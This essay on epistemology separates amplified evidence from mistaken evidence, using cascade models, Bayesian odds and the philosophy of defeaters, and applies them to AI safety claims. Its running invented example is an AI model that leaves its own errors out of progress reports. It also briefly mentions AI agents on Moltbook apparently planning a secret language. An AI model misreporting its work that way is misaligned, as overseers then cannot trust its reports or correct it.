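# Telling amplified evidence from mistaken evidence in AI safety

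## Amplification, error and the inference from one to the other

Suppose an AI laboratory tests one of its models on 100 long programming jobs and reports that in 12 of them the model left its own errors out of its final progress report. Within a week, a thousand posts and articles repeat the result, and a reader who keeps seeing it comes to regard it as settled. The reader then follows the links, finds that they all lead back to the laboratory's one report, and concludes that the result is false.

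The reader has made two opposite mistakes. They first regarded the result as settled because they treated repetitions of one piece of evidence as separate confirmations, which is double counting. They then overcorrected by treating evidence that the claim was amplified as evidence that it is false. The laboratory ran its 100 jobs before anyone posted anything, so the discovery about the posts does not change how informative those jobs are.

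Both mistakes are easy to make in AI safety because much of the evidence comes from a single source, such as a developer's own tests or an argument in one essay. Few readers can repeat the work, and most learn of it second-hand. How often they encounter it depends on many things besides its quality.

A signal is a report, score, demonstration or argument that someone offers as evidence for a claim. Root evidence is the original observation, experiment or argument behind the repetitions. In the invented case, it is the 100 jobs. Amplification is growth in a signal's prominence that comes from its existing prominence and not from new evidence. If a second laboratory ran the test again and got a similar figure, the claim would also become more prominent, but that growth would not count as amplification because it would rest on new root evidence. Amplification does not require an information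 cascade, which is a sequence in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

The words "signal" and "amplification" come from research on how the public reacts to hazards. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, took them from communications theory, where a message travels from a source through a series of transmitters, each of which strengthens some signals and weakens others. They observed that people tend to believe a factual statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, though critics still took the word "amplification" to imply one. According to the James Hutton Institute, the sociologist Arie Rip asked whether the theory expressed value judgements or described objective miscalculation. Defining amplification by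 what makes a signal prominent avoids the dispute, since a signal can become prominent whether the claim behind it is true or false.

People do make both mistakes, although the evidence for double counting is more direct. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it came from a single primary source as when it came from independent ones. The nearest precedent for overcorrection is fieldwork by Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, who interviewed farmers, officials, mothers of young children and others about outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect humans. Busby and Onggo had expected lay people to use authoritative statements to correct their own tentative views, but found no sign of it. People took the gap between their own view and someone else's as proof that the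 other side was exaggerating or playing down the risk. One group thought a 2007 outbreak of bird flu in England was serious, and attributed the official reassurance to a conspiracy between industry and government. This is related to overcorrection but not the same, because the interviewees inferred distortion from disagreement, whereas the reader in the invented case infers error from amplification. Both rely on a theory about how a message came to be sent instead of examining the message.

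### How prominence feeds on itself

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the loop in an experiment on AI agents. Chupilkin gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and asked which they would read in full. In one version, randomly chosen papers started with five selections already counted, and later agents could see the counts. Agents chose those papers 60% of the time, compared with 14.45% for papers without the head start. The head starts were random, so they carried no information about the papers.

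A larger version of the experiment, with 1,000 agents and no planted head starts, suggests that popularity among the agents was not just noise. Agents who saw earlier choices concentrated on fewer papers than agents who chose alone, but the two groups ranked the papers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.953. Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a similar pattern among 14,341 people downloading unfamiliar songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict, yet the best songs rarely did poorly. Both experiments measured what people or agents picked, not what they believed, so they are better evidence about attention than about truth. But they show that much of an item's prominence can come from amplification even when independent judges would have favoured it.

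In the research literature, the loop runs through citations. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that papers shared by social media influencers in AI had median citation counts two to three times higher than closely matched papers the influencers had not shared. Language models may now strengthen the loop by citing papers that are already highly cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real references supplied by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, in fields where the typical median is between 50 and 100.

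Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which developers compare models, gain standing in a similar way. A benchmark that appears alongside a new model can become widely cited because the model is popular, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), and researchers then have to report scores on it because everyone else does. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 safety benchmarks for language models and found that citations went with the prominence of the authors and with code that ran as supplied, but not with standard measures of code quality. (Tidy code is a different thing from a valid test, so the finding does not show that the popular benchmarks measure badly.)

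Viral demonstrations have the shortest feedback loop. In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were allowed to post, appeared to discuss their own consciousness and plan a secret language, and screenshots spread worldwide. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) describes how one agent's post about robot consciousness becomes part of the input of every agent that reads it and prompts more such posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced six of the viral themes and could attribute none to a clearly autonomous agent.

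### Four complaints in one word

People often call much of this "hype", a word that covers at least four distinct complaints about a claim. The invented case can illustrate all of them.

| Complaint | What it would mean for the laboratory's result | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent | A thousand posts repeat it | Counting the posts |
| Unsupported | The laboratory published the figure but no transcripts or scoring rules | Examining what stands behind the figure |
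| Exaggerated | Headlines turn 12 jobs in 100 into "AI routinely lies to its makers" | Comparing the headlines with the result |
| False | The scorers misread the logs, and the model had listed its errors every time | Rescoring the logs or running the jobs again |

A claim can draw any of the first three complaints and still be partly true. An exaggerated claim is right in direction but overstated in size, scope or certainty, so the headline may be wrong while a smaller claim inside it is right. A reader who judges the headline false is likely to dismiss the 12 jobs too.

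Published definitions of hype fit different rows of this table, and some fit two. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, uses the word for how much people want a thing, talk about it and find it exciting, and treats the thing's value as a separate matter, so its definition covers only prominence. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support has to come from well-designed, reproducible research whose findings hold outside the original experiment, and the claim has to describe those findings precisely. Theoretical support has to be a provable derivation from mathematics or statistics. By this definition, the laboratory's result counts as hype in its first week even if it is correct, because nobody has had time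 to reproduce it.

The philosopher Intemann (2022) argues in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* that hype is, at its core, inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of some piece of science, or of the evidence for them. Such exaggeration need not be strictly false, and the underlying science may be sound. In Intemann's example, a newspaper reported a stem cell safety trial in 18 stroke patients under a headline about helping a patient walk. The trial was presumably adequate for testing safety; the problem was what readers would infer from the coverage. Intemann calls exaggeration of risks "alarmism", the term that would fit an overblown warning about AI. Whether a given warning is alarmist depends partly on a value judgement, since people may reasonably act on weaker evidence when ignoring a real danger would do great harm.

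*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, by Blix and Glimmer, defines hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, "when it really can't" or won't. They call it "a lie of exaggeration" and say that calling something hype is at heart a technical claim about feasibility or fact. (They also argue that critics of AI rely on this charge too much, because a tool that falls short of its advertising can still depress wages or serve surveillance.) On this definition, anyone who calls the laboratory's result hype is saying that the model does not do what the laboratory reports.

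Other papers use "hype" for both error and amplification. *The hype effect*, an experiment on how audiences judge AI news, takes hype to involve "exaggeration or amplification", which covers both a misstatement and a mere increase in volume. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, adopt a definition of hype as misrepresentation and overinflation of what AI can do, and in the same passage describe it as the attention and urgency that coverage generates.

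Because "hype" has so many meanings, an argument can shift from one complaint to another without anyone noticing. A critic correctly says that the laboratory's result is hype in Thais's sense, meaning that no independent group has reproduced it. A listener who understands the word as Blix and Glimmer do concludes that the model reports its errors after all, although nobody has looked at the model in the meantime. The shift can also begin a step earlier, when someone calls the result hype only because it is everywhere.

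Thais's paper shows how easily one can move from calling a claim amplified to calling it mistaken. The definition concerns missing support, but the abstract warns of the dangers that arise when capabilities are "overestimated", and judging an estimate too high requires some idea of the right one. Thais does have such an idea for particular claims. One example is an experiment in which Niven and Kao showed that a language model succeeded on a test of argument comprehension because of spurious statistical cues in the data. That would be evidence of error even if the claim had never been popular, whereas meeting the definition is not in itself evidence of error. Thais even allows that one of the forecasts on the list, that language models will replace human writers in many domains, is "entirely possible", though largely ungrounded in the models' proven abilities.

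The gap is widest for claims about the distant future. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coins the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that reach so far ahead that they are nearly impossible to check today. If so, they are also nearly impossible to refute today. It may be fair to call such a promise unsupported, but calling it false would need a separate argument.

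### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds

Arithmetic makes the difference between "unsupported" and "false" exact. The prior odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, before some new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after the evidence, and this rule is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Say that the reader at first gave the claim about the model one chance in five, which is odds of 1:4, and thinks the laboratory's report eight times more probable if the claim is true:

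prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

1:4 × 8 = 8:4 = 2:1

The claim now has a two in three chance of being true. The likelihood ratio of 8 is a judgement about the laboratory and its test, and a reader who thinks the laboratory careless should use a smaller one. If the report turned out to be worthless, equally probable whether the claim is true or false, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would return to 1:4. Only evidence that is more probable if the claim is false, with a likelihood ratio under 1, would lower the odds further. Philosophers call information that only removes support an undercutting defeater, and information that is itself evidence for the opposite claim a rebutting defeater.

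These numbers illustrate both of the reader's mistakes. A reader who counts just two of the thousand posts as further confirmations, each as strong as the report, multiplies the odds by 8 twice more and reaches 128:1. On learning that the posts add no evidence, that reader should lose a great deal of confidence, which is probably why overcorrection feels rigorous. But the odds should fall only to 2:1, where the report alone had put them. Any further fall would require new evidence, and a return to the original 1:4 would require a likelihood ratio of one eighth. Learning that the thousand posts share one source would provide that only if this pattern were eight times more probable for a false result than for a true one, but a true result also usually has only one source in its first week.

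## How much a repeated claim is worth

The thousand posts in the invented case add no evidence because their writers knew only what the laboratory had reported. In real cases, some of the people who repeat a claim about a model have often used the model themselves, and would have objected if the claim had contradicted what they saw. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, but usually far less than one would expect from the number of people repeating it.

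### The cascade model

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the standard economic model of such a crowd in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through its simplest version, in which Ann, Bob, Carol and others decide one after another whether to adopt something. Here, they are engineers deciding whether to adopt the claim that the laboratory's AI model leaves errors out of its reports. The claim is as likely to be true as false. Each engineer tries the AI model once in private, and the trial points to the right answer with probability p, which is above one half. Each sees the earlier engineers' decisions but not their trial results, and wants only to be right.

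Ann goes first and has only her own trial to go on, so she adopts the claim if the trial supported it and rejects it otherwise. Everyone can therefore infer her trial's result from her choice. Suppose she adopts the claim. If Bob's trial also supported it, he adopts it too. If his trial went against it, the two results cancel out, and he tosses a fair coin.

Suppose Bob adopts as well. Carol now knows that Ann's trial supported the claim and that Bob's probably did, since a coin toss is the less likely explanation of his choice. Together these outweigh any single trial, so Carol adopts the claim even if her own trial went against it. This is an information cascade. Because Carol would have adopted in any case, her choice tells Dan, who comes next, nothing about her trial. Dan is in exactly the position Carol was in, and so is everyone after him. (If Bob had rejected the claim, the others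 would have known that his trial and Ann's disagreed, and Carol would have started afresh as if she were first.)

The chance that a cascade is correct follows from Ann's and Bob's choices. If the claim is true, both adopt it when Ann's trial was right and Bob's was either right or wrong but overruled by the coin. This has probability p × (p + (1 − p)/2), which is 0.595 when p is 0.7. Both wrongly reject it with probability 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they split, and the next pair begins again. Dividing the probability of a correct start by the probability of any start gives

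P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)) = 1.19 / 1.58 ≈ 0.75

A cascade is thus right about 75% of the time, whether it contains three engineers or three thousand. It is only slightly stronger evidence than one engineer's private trial. The cascade's likelihood ratio is 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05, and the trial's is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

Someone who saw ten engineers adopt the claim and took them for independent witnesses would raise 2.33 to the tenth power and get a ratio of about 4,800, which is close to certainty. On learning that the ten were a cascade, that person should lower their confidence only to 75%, because Ann's and Bob's trials still count as evidence. A reader who started at the earlier example's odds of 1:4 would end at about 43%, more than double the initial 20%.

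The exact figure depends on the model's details. If undecided engineers trusted their own trials instead of tossing a coin, Bob's choice would reveal his trial as clearly as Ann's does, and a cascade would be right 84% of the time. A respected first speaker makes a cascade less reliable. If everyone knows that Ann's trials are right 71% of the time and the other engineers' only 70%, Bob defers to her at once, and the cascade is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

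Three other assumptions matter more. The trials have to be independent of one another, apart from their common link to the truth. Rejections have to be as visible as adoptions, which is doubtful online, where someone whose trial showed nothing may not bother to post. And each trial has to be right more often than chance. If the engineers believed their trials were informative but the trials were right only 40% of the time, the same formula would make a cascade right 37% of the time. Discovering this would be a reason to think the claim false because the trials were misleading, not because a crowd had adopted it.

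Cascades also require a coarse choice, such as whether to repost something. If each engineer instead published a probability, every private trial would shift it a little, so later engineers could work out what earlier ones had found and the evidence would keep accumulating. Watching others raises an engineer's accuracy from 70% to 75% when only adoptions and rejections are visible, but accuracy would eventually approach 100% if every trial were visible.

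Because so little evidence supports a cascade, it breaks easily. Suppose a hundred engineers have adopted the claim and someone then publishes one new trial that went against it. The odds fall from 3.05 to 1.31, and the next engineer whose own trial is unfavourable now has reason to reject the claim. Even a rumour that the right answer has changed can break a cascade. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the right answer has a 5% chance of changing partway through the sequence, but the crowd has a more than 9% chance of switching sides. So when a crowd suddenly abandons a claim, that is also weak evidence, because the crowd may be reacting to very little.

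### How many sources there really are

Numerical estimates call for a different calculation. Suppose that twenty research groups each estimate how often the model omits its errors, but all of them do it by rescoring the laboratory's original 100 logs. Their scoring may differ, but any bad luck in the choice of those 100 jobs affects all twenty. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two groups, so that r = 0 means unrelated errors and r = 1 means identical ones. If every group is equally accurate, the average of n estimates is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

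effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if everyone repeated the work. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance is higher by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two groups' errors. For twenty groups and r = 0.8, the effective number of independent groups is 20/16.2, or about 1.2.

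More groups of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. One new group that ran its own jobs with equal accuracy would add a whole independent estimate, far more than a thousand further rescorings could. If r were 0.2, the original twenty groups would be worth about four independent estimates.

Readers seldom know r, so they have to judge it from what the groups share. It measures the correlation between the groups' errors, not their answers. Twenty careful groups with separate data will give similar answers because they are all close to the truth, and that agreement is no reason to discount their results.

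### When a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in terms of experts and their followers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, and yet a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio of two agreeing opinions into two factors:

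ratio for both = ratio for the leader × (chance the follower agrees if the leader is right / chance the follower agrees if the leader is wrong)

A blind follower agrees whether the leader is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1. Someone who adopts only 80% of the leader's opinions, or 40%, also adds nothing if they are equally likely to adopt the true ones and the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In the cascade, Carol is one. Bob is not, because he was more likely to agree with Ann if she was right (0.85) than if she was wrong (0.65). Dividing the two gives a factor of 1.31, and multiplying that by Ann's 2.33 gives the cascade's 3.05.

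According to Goldman, a follower's agreement can count as additional evidence in two cases. The follower may reach the opinion independently, such as through their own experiment. Or they may hear the leader's reasons, look for flaws the leader never considered, and agree only after finding none. In both cases, the follower has some chance of catching the leader's mistake.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey denies that any sound rule makes dependent opinions lose their weight, at least among equally competent people. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad takes his answer from Beth. If Chad used some judgement, by checking Beth's answer or at least satisfying himself that she is good at logic, his agreement supports the answer even though he got it from her. If he copied blindly, his agreement is worthless, but Lackey blames his irrationality,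 which means he is not Beth's equal. She therefore sees no need for a rule about dependence in either case.

Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people, who may have never met and may have discovered their method separately, judge the sex of chickens by their strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. If one of them says that a certain chicken is male, the probability that it is male is 90%, and it stays at 90% if all the others agree. Barnett argues that the extra verdicts add nothing because anyone who knew the method could have predicted the agreement. A similar problem would arise if laboratories with no contact all graded their logs with the same AI model, since the grader's mistakes would recur in every laboratory's results.

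Barnett's account also shows how much evidence checking adds. Suppose Chad reworks Beth's answer, has a 50% chance of noticing any mistake, and never spoils a correct answer. He is then certain to agree if Beth is right and agrees half the time if she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If Beth is right 70% of the time, agreement from an independent classmate of equal ability would have a ratio of 2.33. A checker who catches only half the mistakes therefore provides nearly as much evidence as a separate source. But if Chad checks only for show and never changes anything, his agreement was predictable and the ratio is 1.

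Agreement can be unpredictable and still be worthless as evidence, as an example from Barnett shows. Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on anything but a six, and writes down the opposite on a six. Nobody can be sure beforehand that he will agree with her, but his agreement is worthless because the die has nothing to do with logic. For his agreement to count as evidence, the uncertainty about it has to depend on whether Beth's answer is correct. Goldman's ratio already handles this case, because Chad agrees five times out of six whether Beth is right or wrong. It is probably the better tool for that reason, though Barnett presents the two accounts as being in broad agreement. All three philosophers reach the same verdicts about blind copying and genuine checking, but they explain them differently.

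For a claim about AI, Goldman's ratio depends on whether the person repeating the claim would have been less likely to repeat it if it were false. Someone who read a headline would have repeated the false claim anyway, while someone who opened ten of the laboratory's logs might not have.

### Do people discount repetition?

Most experimental evidence suggests that people discount dependent sources too little, though the size of the error varies widely by task. In the first experiment of *The Illusion of Consensus*, 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic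 article. Agreement was 15 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. Most participants could later identify the experts cited, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

A charitable reading of this result is that four journalists who all relied on the same expert may have chosen that expert for being unusually good, much as Chad vets Beth before copying her. The experimenters therefore replaced the journalists with students writing essays on a Swedish tax policy, who could hardly have vetted anyone. They also gave every essay the same six facts, so reading more essays did not mean reading more arguments. The two kinds of consensus still differed by only 1 point.

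In a further experiment, half of the participants said outright that articles with separate sources would be more believable. Yet the ratings of these same people did not differ reliably between the two kinds of consensus. (Their ratings did differ by about 6 points in the right direction, and with roughly 40 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest discount.)

People did much better when the claim was that a bear had appeared on a school campus. Four articles citing four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while four articles citing one witness raised it by 4. Nearly everyone understands that one person's sighting is still one sighting, however many newspapers report it. Economic forecasts are harder to trace back to a single observation, and so are many claims about AI.

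*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) used a task with a single correct answer, which the tasks above lacked, so the error could be measured. Subjects estimated how many items an imaginary container held, using noisy estimates from four computers. Some subjects saw the four estimates separately. Others saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each averaging that estimate with one of the other three. These subjects could recover the original four estimates with simple arithmetic. But anyone who just averages the four numbers shown gives the first computer's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. In one round, the correct average was 7,232, while averaging the numbers shown gave 4,888.

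Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 subjects who saw the overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate estimates. Tripling the stakes barely changed this. However, subjects were split into two groups when Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of subject, with about 17% close to 0 and the rest around 0.8.

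The bias also depended on the design of the task, falling to 0.39 in a version that changed several features and to 0.00 in a less complex version. Drawing participants' attention to the correlation and the underlying independent estimates had large effects. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that most participants had the mathematical skill to get the answer right but approached the problem in the wrong way. If they are right, a reader who traces a claim's sources before forming a view may avoid much of the error.

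People who notice that one report depends on another do not always discount it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 participants one medical and one criminal case, each with a 10% starting probability that the patient had a tumour or the suspect was guilty. Two investigators, a senior who was right 95% of the time and a novice who was right 80% of the time, then both reported that it was so. In one of the two cases, the second investigator had read the first one's report. Participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 out of 100 when the investigator had read it and 11 when not. However, their final probabilities were 84.2% and 86.7%, which did not differ significantly.

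For independent reports, the correct answer is about 89%, so that estimate was close. For dependent reports, the correct answer depends on how much the second investigator relied on the first, which Strittmatter and colleagues did not specify. If the novice had merely repeated the senior's finding, it would be 68%. A drop of two or three points is defensible only if the participants thought that reading the earlier report made almost no difference, and their own ratings suggest they thought otherwise.

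Other experiments have come closer to the cascade model by having informants draw coloured balls from an urn and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. According to *Agenda setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2023), participants trusted a unanimous verdict just as much when the informants had heard one another as when each had answered privately. Richardson and colleagues suspected that this was partly because nothing about the urns suggests that informants would defer to one another. They instead described a team of five choosing between a yellow and a blue model aeroplane. The members voted aloud one by one, and all chose yellow.

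Participants then said which design they thought was better, on a 20-point scale. When they knew nothing about the first speaker, their answers averaged about 5.2 points on the yellow side of the midpoint. When they were told the first speaker was very popular, the average fell to 2.6. A larger version of the research suggests why. Richardson and colleagues showed participants a team in which four of the five members privately preferred blue, but the one who preferred yellow spoke first. If that speaker was popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one other member to switch to yellow in public. If not, only 46 of 120 did. People can evidently recognise a cascade when given a social reason to expect one, but in the experiment with the unanimous vote, suspicion only halved their lean towards yellow.

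## Why amplification alone does not count against a claim

People who learn that a crowd followed a popular first speaker should move back towards the view they would have held without the crowd, and participants in the aeroplane experiment moved part of the way. The reader in the invented case went too far, by reasoning in three steps:

1. The claim is prominent because of feedback.
2. The feedback would have run whether or not the claim was true.
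3. So the claim is false.

Both premises may well be correct. If the second is, the thousand posts were as probable with a false claim as with a true one, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they leave the odds where they were. The premises therefore support only the conclusion that the claim's prominence is no evidence for it. The second premise even conflicts with the reader's conclusion. Prominence could count against the claim only if false claims set off the feedback more readily than true ones, and the premise is that truth makes no difference. (Some feedback does favour false claims, but a critic who relies on this has to give up the second premise and show that the feedback was of that kind.)

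### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

*Justification and Defeat*, by the philosopher Pollock (1994), describes an undercutting defeater as one that removes support by attacking the connection between a reason and its conclusion. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Then you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things of other colours look red. The object's appearance no longer supports the conclusion that it is red, but you have no new reason to think it is another colour, because red objects also look red under red light.

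*Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) has an example closer to the case of the thousand posts. You read on Buzzfeed that a public official got someone to lie under oath. If *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* then independently report that the official did not, their reports rebut the story. Suppose you learn instead that Buzzfeed's reporters relied entirely on one anonymous source with personal interests at stake. You have lost your reason to believe the story, but you have gained no reason to think the official is innocent. The discovery about the posts undermines your evidence less, because the laboratory is not anonymous and anyone can read its report.

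In Pollock's later work, as McGrath presents it, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence would be there only if the conclusion were true. The reader had assumed that a thousand people would not be repeating the claim unless it were true. Finding that they all relied on a single source is an excellent reason to doubt that assumption. To conclude that the claim is false, the reader would have to believe that a thousand people would not be repeating it unless it were false, and they found nothing to suggest that.

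Likelihood ratios can express the same distinction. Let E be the evidence someone already has for a claim and D the new information about it. The two together change the odds as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of D × ratio of E given D

If D only undercuts, its own ratio is 1, and it moves E's ratio closer to 1. If D only rebuts, its own ratio is below 1, and E's ratio stays the same. A defeater that only undercuts can therefore lower the odds to where they stood before E, but no further.

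Some discoveries both undercut and rebut. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, imagines a driver who thinks the fuel tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend finds that the wire between the tank and the gauge is severed, the driver should stop believing the tank is full, but should not start believing it is empty. If the friend instead finds that the factory installed the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, the driver should conclude that the tank is empty. Suppose the tank was equally likely to be full or empty before the driver looked, and a working gauge is right nine times out of ten. A reading of "full" then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and makes a full tank 90% likely. The severed wire changes the ratio to 1 and the probability to 50%. If the reversed gauge is wrong nine times out of ten, the ratio is one ninth and the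 probability is 10%. The reversed float counts against a full tank only because it turns the reading into evidence that the tank is empty, so someone who had not seen the gauge would learn nothing about the tank from hearing of it.

Suppose a laboratory compared two models and reported that the newer one hides more errors, and someone then discovered that a spreadsheet had swapped the models' names. The result would now be evidence that the newer model hides fewer errors, because the discovery was about the root evidence. Learning how the report spread could not reverse the result in this way, because reposting does not change which model produced which logs.

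### How far the reader should come down

Suppose the reader starts with the same 1:4 odds but is a little more sceptical of the laboratory and gives its report a likelihood ratio of 5. They then see ten reposts and treat each as modest further evidence, with a ratio of 2. Together, the ten reposts have a ratio of 1,024.

| What the reader counts | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
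| Nothing yet | 1:4 | 20% |
| The report | 5:4 | 56% |
| The report and ten reposts, as if independent | 1,280:1 | 99.9% |
| The report, once the reader knows that the reposts add nothing | 5:4 | 56% |

A reader who keeps lowering their estimate past 56% has overcorrected, and even real evidence against the claim might not take them below 20%. Pollock describes two equally reliable friends, one of whom says it is raining while the other says it is sunny. Pollock argues that, with nothing else to go on, you should believe neither. Likewise, if a second laboratory of equal quality ran the test and found that the model listed all its errors, that report might have a ratio of one fifth. It would cancel the first report and return the reader to 20%. So a reader who falls below 20% because of the reposts is treating them as stronger evidence against the claim than a failed replication would be.

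Calling the reposts defeated may be too harsh. In an example from *Defeaters and Disqualifiers* (Muñoz, 2018), Alice tells you that Bob has written to her with some news, and you then see Bob's letter. Alice's word now adds nothing, even though the letter proves her right. Muñoz calls this disqualification, meaning that evidence becomes unnecessary without becoming bad. The news is as likely to be true given the letter alone as given both the letter and Alice's word.

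A reader who follows a link from a post to the laboratory's report is in the same position. The post was useful evidence that the report existed until the reader opened the report. After that, the reader no longer needs the post and also knows it was accurate. The post might still help a reader who is unsure whether they understood the report, just as Alice might help if Bob's letter could be a joke.

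Muñoz points out that continuing to rely on Alice is a burden, because you have to remember what she said and reopen the question if she later proves untrustworthy. This may explain some overcorrection. Readers who still base their belief partly on the posts will become less confident when they learn that half the accounts were bots, while those who now base it entirely on the report can disregard the news.

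The news about the bots could also be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a case in which you see Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom's mother then says he was abroad and his twin brother was at the library. Her statement casts doubt on what you saw, until you learn that she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Debunkings of AI claims need the same scrutiny, since they spread by feedback too. If a hundred posts call the laboratory's result "debunked" and all cite one thread, the debunking is only as strong as the evidence in that thread.

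### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief by where it came from. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first thought of benzene as a ring after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is no reason to reject the experiments that later confirmed the idea.

McBrayer argues that the genetic fallacy is not really a fallacy, because a belief's origin is sometimes good evidence about whether it is true. If you draw a marble from an urn and learn that 90% of the marbles in it are white, you have good reason to think yours is white before you look. Similarly, you have reason to accept a belief if it came from a source that is usually right, and to reject it if the source is usually wrong. If the source is right no more or less often than chance, the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

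Critics often confuse the last two cases. McBrayer complains that philosophers call a source "off-track" when it is insensitive to the truth, without saying whether the beliefs it produces are unrelated to the truth or tend to be false. Likewise, someone who shows that a claim spread for reasons unrelated to its truth still needs a further argument that claims spread this way are usually wrong.

Anyone making that further argument has to specify what "this way" covers, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. McBrayer's example is a supposed mental module that detects other agents, which some psychologists use to explain belief in gods. The module looks reliable if one counts all the times it has correctly detected another person, and unreliable if one counts only fairies, goblins and the like. Similarly, the laboratory's result belongs both to viral posts about AI and to test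 results that developers publish about their own models, and these two classes may differ greatly in how often they are right. Whichever class the critic picks, its record matters much less once someone has rescored the logs, just as the make-up of the urn stops mattering when you open your hand and see a black marble.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *The Genetic Fallacy*. He argues that it is a mistake to treat a claim's origin as if it settled the matter when the claim has other support. Without clear evidence, people do need to consider who an idea came from. If a source proves untrustworthy, they should doubt everything they learned from it but not simply reject it all, because "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". Yudkowsky also thinks that accusations about origins sway people more than they should. He gives no data for this, though it would fit the reader's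 mistake.

An attack on a belief's origin can also fail because it addresses evidence that nobody offered. McBrayer discusses Joseph Bulbulia's argument that, according to the best scientific accounts of religion, belief in gods would be widespread whether or not any gods exist. McBrayer accepts that the prevalence of the belief is therefore no evidence for it, but calls this a hollow victory, since hardly any believers defend belief in God by saying that many people share it. Similarly, a critic who proves that the thousand posts are worthless does not weaken the laboratory's case, because the laboratory cited its 100 jobs and never mentioned the posts.

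### When an influence on a belief is a reason for doubt

The reply that the laboratory's evidence is untouched may be too quick for someone who read the report only after a week of posts about it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a mere cause of a belief from its grounds, the reasons that might justify it. But people can be wrong about which of the two is at work. McGrath adapts an example from Scott Sturgeon about a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by its taste but really judges it by its smell. When someone tells her that she is hallucinating smells, she does not see that this threatens her verdict. Likewise, a reader may think they are relying on the report when their belief rests mostly on the posts.

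Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief should change someone's mind. She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction about meaning that those who studied at Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had chosen Oxford and accepted the distinction. He found this disturbing, but if every such influence were a reason to give up a belief, people would have to give up nearly all their beliefs. According to Vavova, White thinks the real worry in these cases is disagreement, because equally able people reached the opposite view. Vavova replies that there could be reason to doubt a belief even if nobody disagreed, for instance if a dictator had brainwashed everyone. In her view, an influence matters when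 it gives a person good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

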